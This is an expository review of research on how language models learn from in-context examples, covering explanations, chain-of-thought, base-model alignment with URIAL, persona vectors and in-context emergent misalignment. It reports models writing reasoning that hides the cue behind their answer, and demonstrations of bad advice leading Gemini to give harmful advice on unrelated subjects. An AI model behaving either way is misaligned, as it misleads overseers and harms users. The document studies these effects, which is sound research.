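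The result depends on the control examples, which the author chooses to reflect what they want. An owner who wants every reply to open with an apology would put apologies in the control replies too, so the measure would not count them as over-copying. If the owner had just happened to apologise in three examples, some control replies would have no apology, and an apology in a reply about Sunday hours would count as over-copying.

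## What explanations and reasoning traces add to examples

Suppose a shop owner gives a model three refund replies as examples and writes a reason next to each: "Short, because the customer reads on a phone." The replies share a length, a topic and an opening apology, and the note shows that she chose the length deliberately. It also shows that her choice depends on the customer reading on a phone, which the model couldn't learn from the short replies alone.

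### What a reason rules out

Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose a reader initially sees a 50% chance that the owner cares about length. An owner who cares might write such a note in one prompt out of five, and one who doesn't might write it in one out of 200. An owner who cares is therefore 40 times as likely to write the note, so seeing it raises the chance that she cares about length from 50% to 40/41, or about 98%.

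The note is also weak evidence about the features it leaves out. Suppose an owner who insists on apologies would explain them in the note half the time. If the reader initially thought there was a 50% chance that she insists on apologies, that chance falls to a third when the note doesn't mention them.

The condition matters when a new message falls outside it. Suppose a hotel manager writes from her office to ask for washing instructions for 200 mugs, to print and put up in the kitchen. The three replies alone suggest a two-sentence answer. A reader who also has the reason can see that brevity has no purpose here and send a full page. The reason also applies to things that appear in none of the replies, such as a wide table, which would be hard to read on a phone.

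### Evidence that reasons can change the rule a model follows

In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) tested this with a game. Objects differ in colour, shape and texture. In each round, the object that is unique in one of these properties earns a reward, but the player isn't told which property counts. The player first experiments by changing one feature of an object and picking it up to see whether it earns a reward. In the last trial, every object is unique in a different property, so the player must use the results of the experiments to choose.

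In one version, the researchers trained simulated agents on data in which the rewarded object was always unique in all three properties at once, so the rewards couldn't show which property mattered. The rule the agents learned depended on the explanations they were also trained to predict. Agents that learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and those that learned to predict explanations about texture chose by texture.

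Those agents learned by changing their weights. To test learning from a prompt instead, Lampinen and colleagues described the game in words to Chinchilla, a base model with 70 billion weights. The prompt had four worked rounds in which the hidden property was always one of two, say colour or shape, followed by a new round in which it was texture. The four rounds fit both a narrow rule (the answer is colour or shape) and a general one (experiment, then act on the result). Chinchilla followed the general rule only when the prompt contained explanations or step-by-step reasoning, and did so most reliably with both. When the new round used one of the two familiar properties, it had some success without either.

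The set-up favoured this result, because the researchers chose the four rounds by testing which ones worked best on the familiar properties. They also had only three prompts per condition. In a broader study, *Can language models learn from explanations in context?* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues added explanations to questions from 40 tasks and compared them with matched control explanations. Only the large models benefited. Explanations also helped in the tests by Si and colleagues, where they were the most effective way to get an instruction-tuned model to use a feature it would not have picked.

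### Where explanations helped little

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, added explanations to the examples for three reading tasks. The first gave made-up facts, such as "Danielle is a student" and "Mary hangs out with Danielle", and asked "Who hangs out with a student?" The second asked questions about four paragraphs, two of them misleading, and the third tested entailment. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from adding an explanation before the answer in each example.

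| Model | Made-up facts | Four paragraphs | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT (175 billion weights) | −10.9 | +2.9 | −4.7 |
| GPT-3 | −2.4 | +5.0 | −2.9 |
| InstructGPT | +3.7 | +5.0 | −15.0 |
| text-davinci-002 | +14.9 | +4.7 | +6.5 |

Only text-davinci-002 improved on all three. Many of the smaller changes are within the variation between sets of examples, which had a standard deviation of up to 8 points.

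An explanation placed before the answer could help by clarifying the task or by leading the model to write out its own steps, which make the answer easier. Ye and Durrett also put the explanation after the answer, which separates these effects because the model then answers before writing any steps. On the task with made-up facts, text-davinci-002 still gained 9.1 points, so the explanations in the examples had helped clarify the task. It gained nothing on the other two tasks.

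The models learned to produce explanations more readily than they learned to produce true ones. When InstructGPT explained before answering questions about the made-up facts, 72.8% of its explanations agreed with the text, though a correct explanation only required repeating two sentences. Asked how many chapters a manga series had, InstructGPT took the figure 64 from the paragraph about a different series and built a two-step argument on it. Untrue explanations were still a useful warning that the answer might be wrong. When InstructGPT gave the answer first, a true explanation came with a right answer, or an untrue one with a wrong answer, in 89.6% of cases.

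Ye and Durrett note that the large gains from explanations in earlier work came from tasks that resemble a program, such as adding numbers. Explaining why an example reply has a certain length is closer to their reading tasks, but they did not test explanations that tell a model which feature of an example to copy.

### Reasoning that is wrong but still useful

In arithmetic, the usual explanation is a reasoning trace, and examples that include one are called chain-of-thought examples. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, asked whether the reasoning in them has to be valid. One example uses this problem: Leah had 32 chocolates, her sister had 42, and they ate 35, so how many are left? The valid trace adds 32 and 42 to get 74, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid trace starts with the sister having 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah,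 adds 35 to get 45, then subtracts 6 to get 39. The 6 has no source and the argument makes no sense, but the final answer is still correct.

They rewrote every example in the prompt this way and tested text-davinci-002 on 800 school maths problems from GSM8K and 125 two-step factual questions from Bamboogle. In other versions they kept the logic but shuffled the steps, or replaced the trace with one about a different question, so that a question about Leah's chocolates was followed by reasoning about the length of Patricia's hair.

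| Reasoning in the examples | Maths problems solved | Score on two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 15.4% | 20.6 |
| Valid | 48.5% | 45.2 |
| Invalid | 39.5% | 39.4 |
| Shuffled | 23.1% | 33.8 |
| About a different question | 11.0% | 23.9 |

Wang and colleagues say that invalid reasoning keeps 80 to 90% of the performance of valid reasoning. It keeps about 73% of the gain over a prompt with no reasoning on maths, and 76% on the questions. The loss is real, since only one of the two prompts gave the right answer on 196 of the maths problems, and on 134 of those it was the prompt with valid reasoning.

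When the examples in the prompt contained invalid reasoning, text-davinci-002 still reasoned validly in almost every case where it got the answer right. When the examples were about a different question, 15 of the 20 outputs that the researchers read were irrelevant to the problem, and many were about stock subjects such as cats and dogs. The model therefore copied the examples' step-by-step form and their irrelevance, but not their bad logic.

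That helps an author who pasted in a faulty solution by accident. But Wang and colleagues point out that the model would have failed if its task had been to produce invalid reasoning, with these examples as its only guide. Flipped labels create the same ambiguity, and here the model's training settled it. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on both kinds of problem with reasoning traces, was barely affected by any of the changes. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) used the same invalid examples on ChatGPT and GPT-4 and found that their accuracy hardly changed.

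### Which parts of a trace matter

In *Text and Patterns*, Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022) divided reasoning traces into symbols (numbers, dates or names), patterns (equations or a fixed sentence structure) and the remaining text, then altered one at a time. Their main model was PaLM with 62 billion weights. The tasks included school maths, working out dates and judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible. For example, "Jamal Murray was perfect from the line" is plausible because Murray plays basketball and the line is part of basketball.

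| Reasoning in the examples | School maths | Sport | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 10.1% | 71.1% | 31.6% |
| Original | 27.4% | 93.7% | 45.2% |
| Placeholders instead of symbols | 25.7% | 92.1% | 37.4% |
| Wrong equations or facts | 24.4% | 46.0% | 44.8% |
| Patterns with no other text | 10.0% | 74.1% | 33.5% |
| People and things that don't match the question | 16.6% | 69.2% | not tested |

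In maths, performance barely dropped when the numbers were replaced with Greek letters or when the examples used false sums such as 5 + 3 = 7. Changing Shawn's toys to Teddy's cookies in the reasoning but not in the question removed more than half of the gain. This agrees with Wang and colleagues' finding that the reasoning has to be about the question it answers. But equations alone did no better than no reasoning, so format by itself was not enough either.

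The claim that validity hardly matters does not hold in the sport column. When the traces assigned players to the wrong sport, accuracy fell to 46.0%, slightly below chance. In an arithmetic problem, a model can recover the right operation from the question, but in the sport task the rule (compare the player's sport with the sport of the action) appears only in the trace. False traces break the link between that rule and the answers.

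On another task, sorting numbers, traces with the numbers 11 to 95 raised PaLM's score from 60.6% to 80.0%, though the questions used single digits. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suspect that the larger numbers made the task clearer. The original example they print sorts the digits 1 to 9, which fits "recite the digits in order" as well as "sort the list", whereas numbers such as 11, 23 and 34 fit only sorting.

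### Reasoning examples for newer models

If the examples in those experiments mainly served to make a model write relevant steps in order, they should do little for a model that already does this. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) reports that result for recent strong models on maths. Worked solutions in the prompt gave no improvement over an instruction to reason step by step, even when more advanced models such as DeepSeek-R1 had written them. Their main remaining effect was to make the output match the expected format.

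Worked solutions can also do harm. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes how models copy steps from an example that merely resembles the question. In one case, the example split the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18, in order to make two four-digit numbers as close as possible. The new question also mentioned the digits 1 to 8, but was about divisibility by 22. The model copied the step and stated that the digits in odd positions and those in even positions each add up to 18. This case is a slightly weak illustration because the step is correct if the number uses each digit once. The two sums total 36, so their difference is even, and it is also less than 22. Divisibility by 11 requires the difference to be a multiple of 11, so it must be 0. However, the model had no reasoning behind the step, and copying it would have led to an error on a similar question with other digits.

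Chung and colleagues, whose work on the order of worked solutions appears above, found that Qwen3 14B with reasoning switched on improved from 66.2% to 73.1% on geometry as the prompt grew from 16 to 128 worked solutions, while writing 24% less reasoning. With reasoning switched off, it scored 65.8% with 128 solutions. Models without a reasoning mode, including a 70-billion-parameter Llama, often got worse as examples were added. Choosing the examples most similar to each question helped in classification. It hurt in maths, where problems with similar wording can need different methods, and even the least similar examples worked better.

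So the finding that worked solutions no longer help may hold for a handful of them but not for a hundred. It also applies less to base models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a new base model, found that longer traces in the examples generally raised scores on a standard maths test. On harder problems, examples could restrict how long the models reasoned, so the developers removed the examples. The models had treated the length of the worked solutions, an incidental feature, as a limit.

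### A few explanations of mistakes

All of these traces explain how to reach a correct answer. A reason can also explain what went wrong with a bad one, and there is recent evidence that this is the more useful kind. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Run the model on training questions, collect its errors, and group similar ones together.
2. Take one typical error from each group. A person writes an explanation of it and revises the text until the model, shown its wrong answer and the explanation, gets the question right.
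3. Have another model, GPT-4o mini, condense these explanations into 50 candidate summaries.
4. Pick one summary and put it at the top of every later prompt.

Between 4 and 11 explanations were enough. To pick a summary, the method compares its effect inside the model with the effect of the explanations themselves. Let Δf be the change in the model's internal state when it reads the explanation of error i, and Δs the change when it reads the summary instead. Each summary gets the score

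J = Σ wᵢ × cos(Δf(i), Δs(i))

where wᵢ is the share of all errors that belong to the group of error i. The summary with the highest score is the one that moves the model in most nearly the same direction as the explanations did, with common errors counting for more.

Avsian and colleagues tested eleven Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5 models on CounterBench, which asks about hypothetical changes, GSM8K, and ReasonIF, which checks whether a model obeys an instruction about how to write its reasoning. They also replaced the human explanations with other material. The table lists the average change in percentage points compared with only asking for step-by-step reasoning.

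| Basis of the summary | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations that a person wrote and checked | +8.66 | +1.55 | +11.99 |
| Explanations by GPT-4o mini, unchecked | −2.49 | −8.31 | −0.50 |
| Correct solutions with no explanation | +0.34 | −2.11 | −0.25 |

The paper gives 8.95 as the average of the top row, but the three figures average 7.4. Either way, the correct solutions added nothing, although they came from the same questions. The comparison with GPT-4o mini changes both the writer and the checking, so it can't show which mattered.

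A summary in the prompt contains no worked cases and reads more like an instruction. Pasting in the explanations unsummarised lowered accuracy by 2 points on average, perhaps because the model has to work out how far each one applies. The shop owner's phone note might work better because it is short and general. A summary made from one model's errors usually helped another model too. Nine of the ten CounterBench summaries made from other models' errors raised the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 7B, by up to 6.7 points, so they can't just have corrected one model's quirks.

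### Asking a model what it took from the examples

Asking a model how it read the examples in a prompt may not reveal what influenced its answer. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples where the right answer was always "(A)". The models then tended to choose (A) for a new question even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that didn't mention the pattern.

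Following the pattern is reasonable. If eight examples have four options each, the chance that (A) is the right answer every time by accident is 1 in 65,536, so a careful reader would suspect that the position means something. But someone who read only the model's argument would not learn why it chose (A).

Some of this may be plain inability. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (2024), Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans built classification tasks from simple rules and tested whether models that had learned the tasks could also state the rules. GPT-3 completely failed on 7 of 10 rules, even after further training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better. The models Tamkin and colleagues tested in 2022 had similar trouble naming the deciding category.

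When models are trained to reason before they answer, their reasoning more often mentions what influenced the answer, but not often enough to rely on. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, put a black square next to the right answer in a series of easy examples, then next to an option of a harder question. They kept only the cases in which the square changed the model's answer, and had another model judge whether the reasoning mentioned the square's influence.

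| Model | Mentioned the square's influence |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the models without reasoning training | 3% |
| A Qwen reasoning model | 17% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 25% |
| A Gemini reasoning model | 35% |

In another test, the prompt warned that some labels in the examples might be wrong, and one example gave a wrong answer to the question that followed. When this changed the Gemini model's answer, its reasoning mentioned the influence 49% of the time, compared with 2% for the best model without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the influence of an opinion credited to a Stanford professor 59% of the time. Models seem to mention the influence of patterns in examples less often than the influence of a sentence that names an answer.

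Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary assistants often don't mention following a hint because of how they are trained. A reward model scores the whole response, and it may score a confident-sounding argument higher than one that discloses the hint. They had no access to the companies' reward models, but GPT-4o, used as a stand-in, preferred the responses that didn't mention the hint. DeepSeek-R1 learned mainly from whether its final answers were right, which puts no such pressure on its reasoning.

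These rates limit what an author can conclude when a model's reasoning doesn't mention a pattern in her examples. Suppose she thinks there is a 50% chance that the pattern is steering the model, and that the model would mention it 25% of the time if so and never otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the chance falls only to 43%.

*A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) also studied the order of answers, mostly in models that handle images as well as text. The models were given 25 examples, with or without a shared misleading pattern. The patterned examples made reasoning models rely on the cue more, but not mention it more often. In the text-only tests, reasoning models seldom mentioned the order of the answers, the cue closest to Turpin and colleagues' "(A)".

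Studies differ widely on how often models acknowledge explicit hints. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 74.8% of the answers influenced by one, compared with 39% in an earlier study. The paper attributes the gap to its plainer hints, its looser standard for acknowledgment and possible updates to the model.

Reading the reasoning can still be useful when it contradicts the answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues found many cases in which a model's reasoning was correct but its final answer contradicted it. In one case, the reasoning stated that a refrigerator looked smaller and further away than a door, but the model answered that the refrigerator was closer.

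## Attitudes and character picked up from examples

An example reply suggests to a model what sort of person would write it, which prompt authors seldom spell out. If the shop owner's three refund replies all grant the refund but grumble about it, as in "You could have checked the size chart, but here is your money," a model might answer the next customer's question about Sunday hours with "Yes, as the sign on the door says." The model would have picked up the bad temper from the examples, even though the topic and wording are new.

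Bayes' rule covers this case too if each hypothesis is a kind of speaker instead of a rule about refunds. Examples on one subject then change what the reader expects on every other, because a bad-tempered person is bad-tempered about both refunds and opening hours, while a rule about refunds applies only to refunds.

A few examples can be enough to change a reader's view of someone's character. Suppose a reader thinks that one adviser in 1,000 is reckless, that reckless advisers always give bad advice, and that careful ones give it by mistake 10% of the time. After three pieces of bad advice, the odds that the adviser is reckless are about even (0.001 × 1 against 0.999 × 0.1³). After five, they are about 100 to 1, and the reader should expect bad advice even on subjects the examples didn't cover.

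### Three examples that turn a base model into an assistant

The first practical use of this kind of carry-over was to make base models answer questions instead of just continuing the text. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, got a base Llama 2 model to chat by retrieving about nine suitable examples for each new request. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, introduced a method called URIAL that uses the same three examples for every request.

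The prompt begins with a short description of a helpful, polite, honest and harmless assistant, followed by three example questions with answers written in the manner of a good assistant. Each answer starts by engaging with the question, uses a numbered list where one makes sense, and ends with a friendly summary. One question asks about renewable energy, and another asks how a detective can get a confession without violating a suspect's rights. The third asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. Its answer comforts the user, suggests better ways to handle the theft and explains what is wrong with torturing the friend. The whole prompt has 1,011 tokens.

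Lin and colleagues tested it on 800 ordinary requests and 200 harmful ones. GPT-4 scored the ordinary answers on five qualities, such as helpfulness and clarity, and ChatGPT scored the others on safety, all from 1 to 5. These are the results for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights:

| Set-up | Average of all six scores | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 |
| Base model, plainly written examples | 3.18 | 1.97 |
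| Base model, examples retrieved for each request | 3.72 | 2.17 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 |
| Chat model trained with human feedback | 4.47 | 5.00 |

Safety rose the most, although only one of the three example questions asks for help hurting someone. The base model seems to have carried the caution of that one answer over to the 200 harmful requests. But some of the gain may come from the description of a harmless assistant, because the set-ups with plain and retrieved examples did not include it.

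The method worked even better on stronger base models. On Mistral 7B it averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for Mistral's own instruction-tuned version, and it scored 4.64 with a different set of three examples. *RIDE* (2025) extended the idea by having a model rewrite the answers in existing examples in a chosen style, to test which styles improve helpfulness and safety.

A model could hardly learn much from so few examples, so the knowledge and the manners must mostly have been there already. *LIMA* (2023) had proposed this as the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which style to use with users. Lin and colleagues tested the hypothesis by having a chat model write an answer, then checking at each position how highly the base version ranked the token that the chat model had chosen.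 The base model ranked the same token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The differences were mostly in words such as "Thank", "However" and "sorry", and they shrank as the answer went on.

That test gives the base model an advantage, because at each position it reads everything the chat model has written so far, and by the tenth word that text already sounds like an assistant. Still, the result fits the idea that a model needs only a few signs to tell who is speaking. Lin and colleagues note that a base model can answer a question fluently once the text starts with "Thank you for asking! The".

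### How much of the assistant the examples supply

Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on more models and on MT-Bench, a standard test that scores two-turn conversations from 1 to 10. Instruction-tuned models usually did better than their base models with URIAL, especially on follow-up questions. GPT-4's base model with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the instruction-tuned GPT-4 scored 8.96 and 9.03.

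Some of URIAL's success came from a setting unrelated to the examples, because Lin and colleagues had made the models always choose the most probable token. With that setting, Mistral 7B (version 0.2) scored 6.61 on MT-Bench without examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Leaving out the description of the assistant made little difference, which suggests that most of the remaining gain came from the examples. The description could still affect safety, which MT-Bench doesn't measure.

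Zhao and colleagues then altered the three examples and compared the scores on the first turn.

| Examples in the prompt | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers from another kind of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Answers without their questions gave nearly the full benefit of complete examples, but in Min and colleagues' classification tests, labels without inputs worked no better than giving no examples. A few paragraphs of patient, well-organised advice show how their writer talks even without the questions, whereas a label conveys little without the text it belongs to.

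Models given URIAL's examples picked up the structure of the conversation as well as the assistant's manner. The examples show an assistant that answers one question and stops, which may be why URIAL did badly on follow-up questions. Mistral scored 5.68 on the second turn with no examples and 5.55 with URIAL. When Zhao and colleagues extended the examples to two turns, Llama's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44.

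### Measuring a change of character

A judge can score a model's answers for rudeness or flattery, but researchers can also look for the change inside the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced a method called persona vectors, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. It starts from the name of a trait and a short description, such as "sycophancy: excessive agreeableness and flattery". One model writes pairs of system prompts, one to bring out the trait and one to suppress it. The model under study answers questions under both, and the researchers subtract its average internal states:

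v = (average state when the prompt encourages the trait) − (average state when the prompt discourages it)

Adding a multiple of v to the model's internal state while it writes strengthens the trait, and a larger multiple strengthens it more. Reading the trait works the other way round. If a is the model's state after some prompt, its position along the trait's direction is

s = (a · v) / |v|

Suppose, with invented numbers, that s is 1 for an ordinary prompt, 7 for a prompt that tells the model to flatter the user, and 4 for a prompt with three fawning example replies. The examples have then moved s halfway from its ordinary value to its value under the instruction, (4 − 1) / (7 − 1) = 0.5, without any instruction to flatter.

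*The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same method to map 240 traits, such as "speculative" and "acerbic". For each trait, it used five pairs of prompts and 2,400 answers on each side, and a judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. It kept only the traits for which enough of the pairs differed by at least 50 points, so the method works only for traits that a prompt can clearly turn on and off.

Base models don't reliably follow a system prompt, so *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a character called Alex in the third person and has the model continue a text that begins "If Alex". Alex wants others to suffer in one version and has a strong moral compass in the other. The base model plays the character by continuing the story, much as it plays an assistant after three examples of an assistant.

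### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Examples can also make a model's character worse. In emergent misalignment, a model learns harmful behaviour from a narrow set of cases and then shows it on unrelated questions. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that Betley and colleagues (2025) found this after fine-tuning models to write insecure code. Those models gave toxic answers to general questions, but models trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational, did not.

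Afonin and colleagues (2026) reported that examples in a prompt can have a similar effect with no change to the weights. Their prompts both exposed the model to harmful text and presented it as a pattern to continue. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated these two factors in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*.

The experiment used eight pieces of bad advice, either on risky investments or on extreme sports, with the same wording and order in both versions of the prompt. In the demonstration version, each piece was the response to a user's question, and the prompt ended with a new question and an empty space for the next response. In the document version, the same eight pieces appeared as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions. The new question was one of 64, some on open-ended topics such as wishes and philosophy and others on safety or making money quickly. A model judge, Claude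 Opus 4.8, scored each answer to the new question from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored at least 50 for coherence and under 30 for alignment.

Results like these can depend on the particular examples, so Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten separate sets of eight examples for each subject. That gave 640 answers for each version. They tested Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

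| Subject of the advice | Misaligned answers after demonstrations | After documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 points |
| Extreme sports | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 points |

The gap was positive for all ten sets in both subjects, ranging from 11 to 44 points. If the two versions were equivalent, all ten results would fall in the same direction only about twice in 1,024 tries. One question came from somebody who felt isolated after moving abroad. After the demonstrations, Gemini recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family at home, whereas after the documents it suggested learning a few basic phrases and building a community.

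Some of the 64 questions are close to the subject of the examples, so topic carry-over could explain part of the gap. Liu and colleagues therefore removed every question about money, physical risk, health, illegality or a person in acute need. On the remaining 35, demonstrations still led to misaligned answers 28.6% of the time for finance and 31.4% for sports, compared with 1.1% and 1.4% for documents. Bad investing tips affected answers about philosophy nearly as often as answers across the full set.

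Two people also rated 320 of the answers without knowing which version had produced each one. They agreed 98% of the time, and a third person settled the six disagreements. They rated 31.3% of answers as misaligned for finance demonstrations and 26.3% for sports demonstrations, compared with 0% and 1.3% for documents. On the same sample, the model judge's rates for demonstrations were 27.5% and 26.3%, so if anything it slightly undercounted misaligned answers.

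### Behaviour to continue and information to consult

The two versions differ in several ways, including the question-and-answer layout, the header above the documents and the empty space at the end. To find out which difference matters, Liu and colleagues put one set of financial advice into eight formats, with 128 answers for each.

| How the prompt presented the bad advice | Misaligned answers |
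|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Documents without the header | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as negative examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers, labelled as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| A log of the assistant's responses | 3.9% |
| The log, with a request to continue in the same manner | 52.3% |
| Documents, with a request to continue in the same manner | 68.0% |

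The question-and-answer layout had almost no effect when a label marked the answers as bad or as someone else's. Documents had the largest effect of all when the prompt asked the model to continue in the same manner. The presence and layout of harmful text therefore mattered less than whether the prompt presented the text as behaviour to continue.

The request alone didn't produce misaligned answers either. Liu and colleagues wrote sound advice on the same subjects, matched in length to the bad advice, and asked for more in the same manner. None of the answers was misaligned, compared with 54.3% after the bad advice. The model needed both bad examples and a reason to imitate them before it gave misaligned answers.

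The demonstrations in the main experiment were blocks of text inside one message, formatted to look like the assistant's past replies. Liu and colleagues also placed the bad advice in real earlier turns of a conversation. Without a request to continue, between 0 and 4.8% of answers were misaligned. With such a request, Gemini's rate rose to 52.4% for finance and 45.7% for sports. An owner who pastes a few old replies into a single prompt and leaves a space for the next may give a stronger cue than a chat history containing the same words.

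### Models that did not follow

Gemini was the most susceptible of the leading models in these tests.

| Model | Subject | After demonstrations | After documents | Answers per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 10.9% | 0% | 128 |
| Grok 4.1 | False beliefs | 12.5% | 0% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | Finance | 1.6% | 0.8% | 128 |
| Kimi K2.5 | False beliefs | 6.2% | 0% | 128 |
| GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 | Finance and false beliefs | 0% | 0% | 32 |

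The zeros for the last three models come from small samples. A model that gave misaligned answers 5% of the time would have about a 19% chance of giving none in 32 independent tries. An effect as large as Gemini's would have shown up, but a weak one might not have. Smaller open models from the Qwen and Mistral families showed no consistent gap even with as many as 128 examples. Most of them refused or became incoherent.

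The effect also varied with the subject of the examples. In an earlier run with one set of examples per subject, Gemini gave misaligned answers 4.7% of the time when the examples gave bad medical advice and 40.0% of the time when they gave bad financial advice.

More examples did not make the spread worse. With one set of financial advice, the share of coherent answers that were misaligned was 40.6% after two examples, 39.7% after eight and 7.8% after 64, and Gemini refused more often as the prompt grew. Long runs of bad examples can also weaken a model's safety training, but that is a separate problem, which concerns requests that are themselves harmful. Liu and colleagues warn that, with a single set, the decline could come from the particular examples added rather than their number.

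### Inferring a speaker or continuing a pattern

These results fit the idea that a model infers a speaker from the examples. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model learns to simulate many characters during its initial training, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, eight reckless answers make a reckless character more probable, and that character has reckless opinions about everything. Documents have no such effect because they are evidence about who wrote them, not about who will speak next. A prompt that described a misaligned character, with no examples, also produced misaligned answers. In the finance version it did so 68.8% of the time, compared with 41.4% for demonstrations in the same experiment.

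The real conversation histories are harder to explain this way. A speaker's own past replies ought to be the best evidence of its character, yet they had very little effect without a request to continue. Perhaps instruction tuning makes the careful Assistant so probable at the start that eight bad replies look like lapses. In the adviser example, if the odds against a reckless speaker start at a billion to one, they are still 10 to 1 after eight bad answers, each of which a careful speaker would give 10% of the time. But this wouldn't explain why the same advice had more effect as demonstrations inside one message.

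*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested inference about a speaker more directly. It fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on descriptions of invented chatbots, each with a name and a characteristic behaviour, then showed them example replies in the style of one of the chatbots. The models were fairly good at identifying that chatbot's behaviour but mostly failed to name it, with one exception. They may have picked up the style without working out which chatbot it belonged to.

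A simpler account is that the model continues a pattern, as induction heads do. Literal copying can't produce advice about loneliness from examples about investments, but a looser mechanism might match "a question, then a reckless answer" and continue with another reckless answer. This explains why the empty space at the end of the prompt matters, but not why the words "negative examples" reduced the effect to zero, since the prompt still contained the pattern of questions and reckless answers. The mechanism must also respond to how the prompt describes the examples.

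Liu and colleagues add a third possibility, that the model is following instructions. A request to continue in the same manner is an instruction, and a series of examples with a blank at the end is an implicit one. Someone who writes eight reckless answers and leaves a blank for a ninth may well want another reckless answer. If so, Gemini read the prompt's intent correctly and failed by acting on it. Afonin and colleagues give a similar explanation, that staying safe conflicts with following the context.

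Models may differ in whether they infer something about the speaker or simply obey the request to continue. Liu and colleagues also presented the bad advice as the output of an outside tool, followed by the same request. For finance, Gemini followed the advice 44.8% of the time when it came from the tool and 52.4% when it appeared as the assistant's own replies. Grok gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after its own supposed replies and only 1.0% after the tool's. Grok's behaviour depends on who seems to have spoken, as inference about a speaker predicts, while Gemini's looks more like obedience to the request. Grok's difference, though large, was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

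The researchers looked for a mechanism in the open model gpt-oss-20B and found a direction in its internal states that distinguished the condition combining harmful advice with a request to continue from the other conditions. Adding or removing that direction did not reliably change the model's behavior, so they make no claim about the cause.

### The case that nothing mysterious is happening

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that a misaligned model has acquired an evil character. They argue that the bad behaviour spreads like any other learned behaviour, strongly to questions that resemble the training data and weakly to the rest. Their evidence comes mainly from fine-tuning. For each of 822 test prompts, they measured the distance between the prompt and the harmful training data in the internal states of the model before training:

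distance = 1 − cos(state for the prompt, average state for the training data)

After the harmful training, a judge scored each answer for evilness from 0 to 100. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, where −1 would mean that evilness always falls as distance grows. This figure somewhat overstates the relationship, because the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation, although many other layers showed the same trend. Changing the format of the training data but not its content, for example from advice to code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average, which would be surprising if the model had simply become evil.

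They also compared fine-tuning with two ways of prompting for a bad character, using 2,000 prompts and four models:

| Source of the bad behaviour | Average evilness | Average correlation with distance |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | 27.7 | −0.75 |
| A system prompt telling the model to be evil | 49.9 | −0.08 |
| Eight evil answers as examples | 17.5 | +0.43 |

Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does something different from a change of character. But the results vary a good deal around the averages. For Olmo, one of the four models, the evil system prompt gave a correlation of −0.66, about the same as fine-tuning.

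The comparison is also weak evidence on whether behaviour from narrow examples in a prompt spreads by resemblance. The eight examples here were evil answers to general questions, so there was no narrow subject for the behaviour to spread from. The distances also appear to be measured from the insecure code used in fine-tuning, which is unrelated to those examples. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues removed questions near the subject of the examples, and Gemini's rate of misaligned answers for finance fell only from 30.6% to 28.6%. That suggests resemblance matters less in a prompt than in fine-tuning, although sorting questions by subject is a much cruder measure than a distance between internal states. Neither team measured the distance from the eight examples to each of the 64 questions, which would be a better test.

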